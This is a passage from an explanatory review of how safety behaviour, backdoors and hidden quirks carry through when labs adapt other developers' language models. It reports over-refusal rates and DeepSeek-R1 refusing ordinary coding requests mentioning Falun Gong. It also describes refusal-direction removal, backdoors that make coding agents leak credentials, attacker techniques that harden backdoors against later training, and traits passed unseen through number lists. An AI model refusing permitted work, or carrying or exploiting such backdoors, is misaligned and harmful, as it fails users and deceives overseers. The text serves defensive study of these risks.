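A model learns a language from very large amounts of text, and a safety dataset adds little to that. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured ability with Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages. Before safety training, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% in English and 40.9% in Lithuanian. After training on safety examples in four different mixes of languages, it scored between 64.3% and 64.5% in English and between 40.4% and 41.0% in Lithuanian. Their 70-billion-parameter model scored 61.3% in Lithuanian before safety training, so the choice of upstream model changed the Lithuanian score by about 20 points, while safety training changed it by less than one.

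A model's writing can get worse without its multiple-choice scores showing it. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks in each language and had another model score the replies. After safety training, the smaller model's fluency and correctness fell more in languages with less training text, such as Latvian, than in widely used ones. In the languages with less training text, it did better when a separate program translated the task into English and the reply back. Translation also helped the original Llama instruct model, so the safety training had not caused all of the weakness.

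Safety training can do more damage to reasoning. Under Neuwinger and colleagues' training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus 8B's from 63.3% to 51.4%. The researchers suspect that the general instruction data they mixed with the safety examples caused the drop. Their maths test was in English, so it can't show whether other languages lost more. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested maths in several languages after safety training that changed less than 1% of the weights. Llama-3.1-8B's score went from 40.7% to 40.9%, while training all the weights caused the largest losses. The harm therefore seems to depend heavily on how the lab trains the model.

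### Two studies that seem to disagree

Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training carried over almost completely to languages it had left out. Krasnodębska and colleagues concluded that training in English alone does not make a model safe in other languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues began with 2,500 harmful English prompts. They replaced the words that made each prompt harmful with labelled gaps, translated the rest, and then filled the gaps with harmful or harmless terms. This produced over a million prompts in 44 languages, including pairs that differed only in whether they were harmful. They trained several models on refusals and helpful answers to these prompts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three instruct models answered harmfully, averaged over the non-English languages.

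| Instruct model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 untrained languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other people had altered to stop refusing by editing out the refusal direction. They trained the models to refuse again, using DPO on 2,889 pairs of replies per language, and varied which languages the training included. The next table shows the percentage of harmful answers on a test with 1,400 requests in each language. The widely used languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the less used ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

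| Languages in the training | Pairs | 8B, widely used | 8B, less used | 70B, widely used | 70B, less used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six widely used | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The most obvious explanation for the disagreement is the mix of training languages, since one study trained on 44 languages and the other drew its conclusion from training on one. The results for the 70B model fit this. In the less used languages, its rate of harmful answers was 9.06% after training in English only, 5.18% after training in six languages including English, and 0.77% after training in all 12. In Slovenian, the rate after English-only training was 19.8%. However, the amount of data grew with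 the number of languages, so either could be responsible.

Unlike the 70B model, the 8B model gave fewer harmful answers on average after English-only training (2.52%) than after training in all 12 languages (3.52%), even though the English-only training used a twelfth of the data. This difference is small enough to be due to chance variation between training runs. The paper's text describes the 12-language mix as best for both sizes, but its figures show this only for the 70B model.

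The models in Neuwinger and colleagues' table have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B model is a fairer comparison than their 70B model. At that size, the two studies largely agree that refusals carry over to languages the training left out. The 70B results conflict with this, but size may not be the only reason. Krasnodębska and colleagues call their smaller model a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but they link to NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, another developer's derivative that may have had a different training history.

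After English-only training, the smaller model had a low rate of harmful answers, but the share of its replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It probably switched to English, where its new refusals were strongest. The 70B model kept replying in the user's language and gave more harmful answers. A lab that measured only harmful answers would therefore prefer the smaller model's result, even though it was worse for many users.

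The choice of training language matters even when the amount of data is fixed. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model separately in each language. Averaged over all 12 test languages, the model gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests after training in English, 3.5% after French and 20.8% after Latvian. The Latvian-trained model gave harmful answers to only 8.1% of the Latvian requests, but to 35% of the English ones.

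Training on related languages may have helped the untrained ones in Neuwinger and colleagues' study. Many of the 16 untrained languages have close relatives among the 44 trained ones, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Portuguese for Galician. But a close relative can't be essential, because Apertus also improved greatly in Basque and Georgian, which have none among the trained languages. Apertus did poorly in two untrained languages, still giving harmful answers after training to 6.9% of requests in Hausa and 9.7% in Zulu. Without those two, its average across the untrained languages would be 1.4% instead of 2.3%.

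Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a published Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct derivative trained on the other group's data. On a separate set of harmful requests in nine languages, eight of them outside the 12, it gave harmful answers 0.0% of the time on average, compared with 3.3% for Llama itself. This suggests that training in European languages can carry over to Bengali and Swahili. But the European dataset contains only refusals, with no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the derivative may have become too quick to refuse.

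### The same training affects upstream models differently

Neuwinger and colleagues found that over-refusal depended strongly on the upstream model. The table shows each model's refusal rate, in percent, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Instruct model | English, before | After fine-tuning | After DPO | Other languages, before | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
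| Apertus 8B | 20.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

In other languages, fine-tuning made Apertus refuse only slightly more harmless requests, but it made Olmo refuse about ten times as many. DPO then brought Apertus's refusal rate below its starting level, while Olmo still refused nearly 20% of harmless requests. Olmo's worst result was in Swahili, where its rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Its rate in English hardly changed, so a lab that tested only English would have missed the problem.

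These rates are probably too high for every model, since human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. But all the models received the same prompts, so labeling errors can't easily explain why Olmo's refusals rose so much more than the others'.

Olmo may have ended up refusing far more harmless requests than Llama because it understood these languages less well. It may have learned to refuse requests phrased in a certain way without being able to tell which ones were dangerous. A lab could not have predicted this from Olmo's initial refusal rates, because outside English Llama also started out refusing few harmless requests and giving many harmful answers.

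The results for Amharic also suggest that poor ability in a language can look like safety. Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training included Amharic. It refused almost no harmless Amharic requests before or after the training. The original model may have written Amharic too badly to be harmful, and the training may have improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

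Neuwinger and colleagues also gave the same training to the pretrained Apertus model. Outside English, the resulting model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests and refused 7.7% of harmless ones. The version built from the instruct model had almost the same rates, 1.4% and 6.3%. The added training was therefore enough to produce nearly all of these refusals, and whatever made Apertus respond better than Olmo was probably present after pretraining.

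Some of the instruct model's caution did survive in English. On OR-Bench, another set of requests that merely look harmful, the original Apertus instruct model refused 82.6%. After the added training it refused 34.6%, compared with 23.7% for the version that started from the pretrained model. (The researchers' judge considered about 20% of these prompts truly harmful, so a perfect model would refuse some of them.)

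### How refusal carries over between languages

If a model uses the same mechanism to refuse in every language, strengthening it in one should strengthen it in the rest. Xinpeng Wang, Mingyang Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that the refusal direction, which largely governs whether a model refuses, is shared across languages. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and calculated a separate direction for several of them. Removing the English direction stopped models from refusing in other languages too, and the German, Chinese and Thai directions worked nearly as well. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, the only one of the 13 languages with very little text available for training.

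Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests in each language, first normally and then without the refusal direction calculated from the language on the left.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
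|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The transfer was one-sided. Removing the English direction eliminated nearly all refusals in every language, but removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English. The model refused so little in Bashkir and Tajik to begin with that Ivanova also measured how much of the remaining room for change each removal used up:

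$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *c* is the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse. A score of 1 means that removing the direction eliminated every remaining refusal, and 0 means that it had no effect. The English direction scored 0.81 on Bashkir. The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 on Bashkir because removing it increased refusals, though the score exaggerates small changes when so few refusals remain to be eliminated.

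Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised the failure rate from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. The Tajik direction appears to be a weaker or noisier version of the English one.

The few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik depended on the English direction, so the languages seem to share one refusal mechanism. Refusals seem to be rare because the model has trouble detecting harmful requests in languages it handles poorly. Its activations for harmful and harmless prompts were well separated in English, less so in Belarusian and hardly at all in Bashkir. When Ivanova strengthened the English direction, failures fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Added training in English might therefore strengthen the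 shared mechanism but do little for a language in which harmful requests rarely activate it.

These failure rates may overstate the danger, because Ivanova counted every reply that was not a refusal as a failure, including any useless replies. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests but gave a harmful answer to only 16%. The prompts were also machine translations, which Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She considers the Bashkir check the least reliable.

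A shared refusal mechanism can still be linked to the language of the reply. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined this in eight languages in the Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B instruct models. They broke each model's activations into features, then looked for those that predicted harmful replies and those that identified the language of the prompt. The two kinds of feature pointed in similar directions in the later layers of Llama and Qwen, but were largely separate in Gemma.

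To test whether this mattered, they switched off the five features most strongly associated with harmful answers in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their replies in Hindi, while Gemma kept replying in it. In another experiment, they replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. Qwen's share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, compared with 5 for Gemma and less than 1 for Llama. Choosing features unrelated to language kept Qwen writing in Vietnamese but reduced harmful answers less.

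These experiments edited a few features directly instead of training the model, so they don't prove why English-only training made the smaller Llama model switch languages. They do show that editing a model's safety features can change its language as a side effect, and that this risk differs between upstream models. They also give a reason to doubt that English is the natural language to train in, because of the eight languages, English shared the fewest safety features with the others.

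Miao and colleagues looked for shared mechanisms at a larger scale. They identified neurons that contributed to refusals, then traced which ones were active together or affected each other from one layer to the next. They call these chains safety pathways, and a small set of them appeared both in English and in the other languages. Disrupting this shared set raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate in the other languages from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disrupting the same number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. Disrupting the shared pathways in Llama-3.1-8B raised the rate from 31.4% to 52.7%.

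The researchers then trained only the weights connected with the English safety pathways, using harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation. Llama's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on one test. In another experiment, with Gemma 2 9B, they left one language at a time out of the training, and the average attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Bengali still had the highest rate, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%.

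The evidence that the choice of pathways matters is strong for Gemma and Qwen but weaker for Llama. On one test, training random pathways reduced Llama's attack success rate from 20.9% to 1.6%, while training the same number of chosen pathways reduced it to 0.9%. Training almost any part of Llama's weights on a few refusal examples may have been enough, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what it needed from Meta's training.

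### Adding a language to a model that already refuses

Many labs instead start with an instruct model that refuses well in English and train it on a language it knows poorly, usually without any safety examples. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of safety in such languages. One of them, by Upadhayay and Behzadan, found that training a model on a new language can weaken its refusals even when all the new text is harmless. This also happened with invented languages, so the cause can't be harmful material hidden in ordinary foreign text.

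Training on harmless text in a language the model already knows also weakens refusals, so it is unclear how much of this loss comes from the new language. Training a second copy of the model on the same amount of such text would show the difference.

Teaching a model a new language may also create a new risk. A model that barely understands Tamil can't give much harmful help in it. If training makes the model fluent in Tamil but its refusals don't carry over, it becomes more dangerous in Tamil, even if it refuses as before in English. The lab therefore has more need to test refusals in Tamil as the model's Tamil improves.

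SEA-LION, a family of models from the government-funded programme AI Singapore, is a prominent example of this kind of derivative. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* reported in November 2025 that the programme had moved from Meta's models to Alibaba's. The new version of SEA-LION is built on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*, the further training used over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists seven languages in this training, including Burmese, Tamil and Thai.

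The added text was less than a three-hundredth of what Alibaba had used, so most of the model's knowledge still comes from Alibaba's training. The model probably started with Alibaba's refusals too, because AI Singapore must have continued pretraining from the instruct model unless Alibaba privately supplied the unreleased pretrained version. AI Singapore did start from an instruct model for a smaller related model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, whose model card lists Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as the starting point.

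To make a newer model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore started from Qwen3.6-27B in May 2026, trained it to imitate a much larger Qwen model on Southeast Asian instruction data, and merged the resulting models. In the model card, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that nobody tested it against adversarial prompts, and it tells users to do their own safety training.

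The card's warning presumably means only that AI Singapore added no safety training of its own, since Qwen3.6-27B is a finished reasoning model that may well refuse many requests. AI Singapore's version could have kept those refusals, lost them, or kept them only in English and Chinese. It could also have inherited Alibaba's political refusals. Someone who follows the card's advice and adds more safety training would not know which refusals the model already had.

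AI Singapore did measure the other two things that can change in a language, the model's ability and whether it answers in the right language. It tested ability with SEA-HELM, a set of Southeast Asian language tasks that includes translation, reasoning and cultural knowledge. Its instruction-following test counts a correct answer in the wrong language as a failure. SEA-HELM also includes a toxicity task, but this checks whether a model can recognise toxic text, not whether it refuses to write any. None of the tests on the model card measures refusals. Sakana AI did publish refusal rates for its Namazu models, but only on sensitive political questions.

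The most recent version has a different upstream model, NVIDIA's Nemotron. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes continued pretraining on Southeast Asian text, followed by instruction training. The larger of the resulting models improved in all seven Southeast Asian languages tested. A user who moves from the Qwen version to this one therefore gets different inherited refusals under the same family name, and would need to test refusals again.

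### Testing a multilingual derivative

The most informative test gives the upstream model and the derivative the same harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary questions in every language the derivative is meant for. For every reply, the lab should record whether the model refused, gave harmful help, used the right language and wrote text that made sense. A model that rarely gives harmful answers but also rarely refuses may be unable to write the language, and it could become dangerous when someone improves it.

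The test should also cover languages that the added training left out, including some with no close relative in the training data and some that the upstream model knows poorly. The lab should publish results for each language, because an average of 2.3% can hide 9.7% in Zulu. It should also test English, even if it trained only on other languages, because the model trained on Latvian failed most often in English.

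Translated prompts are a good start, but they miss some failures. Neuwinger and colleagues made versions of their requests that mention local groups, places and events. When the rest of the wording stayed the same, these versions got harmful answers about as often as the ordinary translations, but fewer than half of the failures appeared with both. Of the failures that appeared with only one, about 45% appeared only with the local version.

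Native speakers should read at least a sample of the prompts and replies, since an automated judge may be unreliable in the same languages where the model is weak. The rest of the work is modest, since 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless lookalikes in English and each of SEA-LION's seven languages would come to 3,200 prompts per model. Running them on Qwen3.6-27B and on the SEA-LION model made from it would show which of Alibaba's refusals survived in each language.

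## Which hidden faults and habits pass through the added training?

A lab that adapts another developer's model usually knows to test its refusals, and may test its political leanings and its behavior in different languages. The model can also have *quirks*, which are undocumented habits or faults. Some are accidents of training, while others are *backdoors*, where someone has trained the model to misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

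A quirk can survive because training mainly changes behaviour on inputs that resemble the training examples. Suppose a model writes careless code whenever a prompt mentions a certain town. If none of the second lab's examples mentions the town, the training never penalises the careless code, and the released model will probably still write it.

This reasoning sometimes fails, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights. Maths training can weaken refusals even though no maths problem calls for one, and it can weaken a quirk in the same way. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with a standard approximation for one small training step:

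$$L_q(\theta') \approx L_q(\theta) - \eta\, g_q \cdot g_t$$

*L_q* measures how unlikely the model is to show the quirk, so a lower value means a stronger quirk. The weights are θ before the training step and θ′ after it, and η is the step size. The gradients *g_q* and *g_t* show how changing each weight would affect *L_q* and the errors on the lab's own training task, respectively. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the quirk stays about the same. The harmless training strengthens the quirk if the product is positive and weakens it if the product is negative.

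In the three backdoored models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the product was negative at the start, and harmless training did remove most of the backdoor. But the formula covers only one training step, and the gradients change as training continues, so a lab can't use it to predict the result of a full run.

### Backdoors after further training

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with safety training. One backdoor made a model write code with security holes. According to a summary by Huang, Puri and colleagues in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some of the planted behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The adversarial training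 may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

Newer experiments test agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models so that a trigger would make them leak private credentials. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting company might, first with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless records of agents fixing software, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful fixes. Cursor trained Composer 2 in a similar order, with continued pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning.

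The table shows how many of 100 tests with the trigger made each model attempt the leak. The trigger could appear anywhere in the agent's work in the main test, and appeared at the first possible point in the other.

| Model size | Main test, after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
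| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor and reinforcement learning left the rest almost unchanged. The evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor is weaker. The rise from 6 to 12 is the only large one in the table, and with 100 tests it could easily be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues say that they don't know whether such increases would happen again. (Hubinger and colleagues saw a slight rise in one of their setups too, and thought it might be noise or an improvement in the model's coding.)

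An attacker who expects the later training can also prepare for it. Zhan and colleagues modified the 7-billion-parameter model in advance to make its backdoor more durable, without access to the second lab's training data. The leak then succeeded in 74 tests after fine-tuning and 76 after reinforcement learning.

### Why the studies disagree

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors survived much better. They planted backdoors in agents that use business software and agents that browse the web, then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% for the software agents and at 100% for the web agents.

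The share of poisoned data doesn't seem to explain the difference. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 50% of the data for the software agents and 25% for the web agents, and Zhan and colleagues included the trigger in half of the examples they used to plant their backdoor.

The strength of the original backdoor better explains whether it survives later training. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one model that differed in how much probability they gave to the planted response. After identical harmless training, the weakest versions kept a success rate of only 23%, while the strongest kept up to 95%. A lab can't detect this difference from the success rate before training, because that rate can't exceed 100% however strong the backdoor is.

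The two studies also counted success differently. Zhan and colleagues checked a single reply after the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues let the agent work through a whole task and counted a success if it performed the malicious action at any point. If the trigger were present throughout and the steps were independent, an agent with a 20% chance of misbehaving at each step would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of misbehaving at least once in ten steps. Some of the gap between 20% and 90% may therefore come from the difference in counting.

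Differences in the clean data may have mattered for the software agents. Only 70 of their clean examples came from the airline tasks that the researchers tested, and the rest showed general tool use. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, used long records of the same kind of work in which they had planted the backdoor. But such differences can't explain the web result, because Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their web agents on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned, and the backdoor still worked every time.

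In both studies, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues trained another backdoored software agent on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in this training, and even if it had, the agent could have leaked data and still earned the full reward by finishing the task.

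Huang and colleagues studied a different kind of further training. They assumed that a lab suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The lab plants a second backdoor with a trigger of its own choosing, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor as well. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor had these effects on the first:

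| Outcome | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | about 56% |
| Rerouted: the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action | 19% |
| Persisted | 15% |
| Partly survived | 10% |

Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of what was left of the original. After this, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, which suggests that similar triggers rely on some of the same mechanisms in the model.

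These figures are weak evidence about ordinary safety training, which doesn't plant backdoors. Rerouting, in particular, needs a second planted action for the old trigger to set off. The method was also less effective when the model had several backdoors at once, and planting a new one erased only about 36% of the originals.

Good performance on ordinary tasks can't rule out a backdoor. The backdoored agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data. Poor performance may still reveal a crude backdoor. In Zhan and colleagues' study, planting a backdoor in a 30-billion-parameter model cut the number of programming tasks it could solve from 101 to 20 out of 300.

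### Accidental quirks in DeepSeek-R1's code

A quirk can cause harm even if nobody planted it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of whether irrelevant political details affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. The security company ran the open weights without the filters in DeepSeek's own service. It paired each of 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of a short description of the customer and ran every prompt five times.

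With no such description, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. This rose to 27.2% when the description was of an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In one follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community but left out login checks, so anyone could open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club produced some flaws, but none as serious.

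There were about 250 programs for each description, so the Tibet result means roughly 68 flawed programs instead of 48. Among 121 descriptions, a few differences of this size could arise by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for why the effect was strongest for subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Another model scored the code, and its ratings of whether code was vulnerable matched a human reviewer's in 91% of a sample of 85 programs.

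CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow official political positions may have given it negative associations with these groups, which then affected the code it wrote for them. If so, testing the model's political answers would not reveal this side effect.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. By contrast, R1 usually skipped its reasoning when it gave the set answers that Naseh and colleagues studied. A lab that tried to remove the censorship by making the model reason first might therefore miss the coding refusals.

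CrowdStrike tested one related model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and found much the same pattern, often in a more extreme form. This is surprising because Naseh and colleagues found very little of R1's political censorship in that model, which started with Llama's weights and learned from R1 only through its text. Either the text passed on the coding fault more effectively than the censorship, or Llama already reacted to these descriptions. Running the same prompts on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct would help decide between these explanations. CrowdStrike also tested a Western model with 70 billion parameters, but didn't name it.

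MAI-DS-R1 and R1-1776 would be the more useful comparison for a lab that starts from R1's own weights. Their makers trained them to answer political questions, and a programming task that mentions Tibet looks quite different from those examples. By the general argument about survival, the fault could easily have remained in both. But the training also changed how they respond to the names of these groups, so it might have removed the fault unintentionally.

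Derivatives also share vulnerabilities with the model they started from. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a released model worked better against its derivatives than attacks developed on unrelated models did.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Added training can also introduce new quirks through subliminal learning, even when the training text looks harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, a model with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model came to prefer the same animal after being trained on those numbers.

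Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) to tell the teacher to love a certain animal. The teacher then continued lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discarded any reply that contained anything else. They trained the student on 10,000 of these replies, without the animal instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. Before the training, 8.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, this rose to as much as 50.4% when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt, and reached 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

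The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, θ₀. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table showing how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

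$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student either moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction or doesn't move. This is true whatever the input is about, which is why lists of numbers can pass on a liking for wolves. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer *J*Δ and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the same weights, the argument doesn't show that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice the trait.

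Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's instruction acted much like adding one fixed direction to its activations, and that training on the numbers gave the student a similar direction. Restoring the student's original activations along this direction removed more than half of the new preference. The direction also predicted which traits would pass to the student. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to the original model didn't change its answers, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

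A direction that means "wolf" in one model means something else in another, which would explain why Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. When Blank and colleagues added OLMo's own trait directions, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written when given the same trait.

### How far the effect depends on a shared starting model

Later results have made the effect look both more fragile and more general. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the low-rank adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time was given the system prompt used in its training, while students trained the same way but tested with no system prompt did so at most 13.1% of the time. A lab that tests its model under only one prompt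 could therefore miss a trait that customers see under another.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree that the effect needs an adapter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, they produced it while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common, using versions of Pythia that differ only in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They trained thousands of students on numbers and compared them with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal.

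| What teacher and student shared | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect doesn't require a shared starting model, but it was usually tiny without one. Among the exceptions, one student that shared neither property with its teacher gained 61.1 points. The preference also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in design.

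A shared starting model no longer gave a consistent advantage when the student learned from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, rather than from the teacher's text alone. In this form of distillation, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Removing animal names from the comparison of teacher and student probabilities greatly reduced the effect, so the probabilities probably passed on much of the preference quite directly. A lab that distils this way can't rely on a teacher from an unrelated family to prevent such transfer.

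Ordinary prose can also transmit more than lists of numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text passed positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another, though only under certain conditions. Such text may contain hints in its words and topics that a filter misses, so this may be closer to ordinary learning than the number experiments are.

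Numbers can pass on a preference without containing anything like a hidden message. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their training data with random ones, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. These still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They shifted models' favourite animals by training them on random numbers and leaving certain numbers out of the training calculation. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different random seeds, so it is hard to see how anyone could screen a dataset for such effects without knowing which model will learn from it.

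Nearly all of these results concern favourite animals, and the Pythia students with the strongest effects had often trained for so long that their general language ability suffered. The results don't show how often a serious fault would pass between commercial models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's exact trait could miss some of what they picked up.

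### Training on the upstream model's own text

A second lab often gets its training data from the model it is adapting. Microsoft reportedly used R1's answers to train MAI-DS-R1, and Fang and colleagues had upstream models write their own safety examples. The teacher and student then share a starting model, which is when text unrelated to a trait passes it on most readily.

If the lab uses the upstream model exactly as released, the student already has the teacher's traits. In the argument above, Δ is zero, so the text passes on nothing new. But once the added training has changed the student by δ, training on the upstream model's text pulls it back by about η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. Replay methods use this pull to preserve refusals. It should preserve hidden faults just as well, because the calculation is the same for a refusal the lab wants to keep and a quirk it doesn't know about.

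The risk of adding a new fault or habit is greater when the lab gives the teacher special instructions, as many labs do to get safer or more detailed answers. Nief et al. and Blank et al. created their teachers this way, using only a system prompt. If the instruction also makes the teacher more evasive or more flattering, the student may learn that too, even from answers where a reader would see no sign of it.

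Text from another lab's derivative of the same model may be the riskiest choice, because that derivative shares nearly all of its training history with the student but may have acquired its own faults. Filtering the text for bad content would give limited protection, since the filters in these experiments removed everything except numbers and the preference still passed to the student. Text from an unrelated model would be safer in this respect, though the student would still learn whatever that model's answers openly express.

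### What audits for unknown quirks can find

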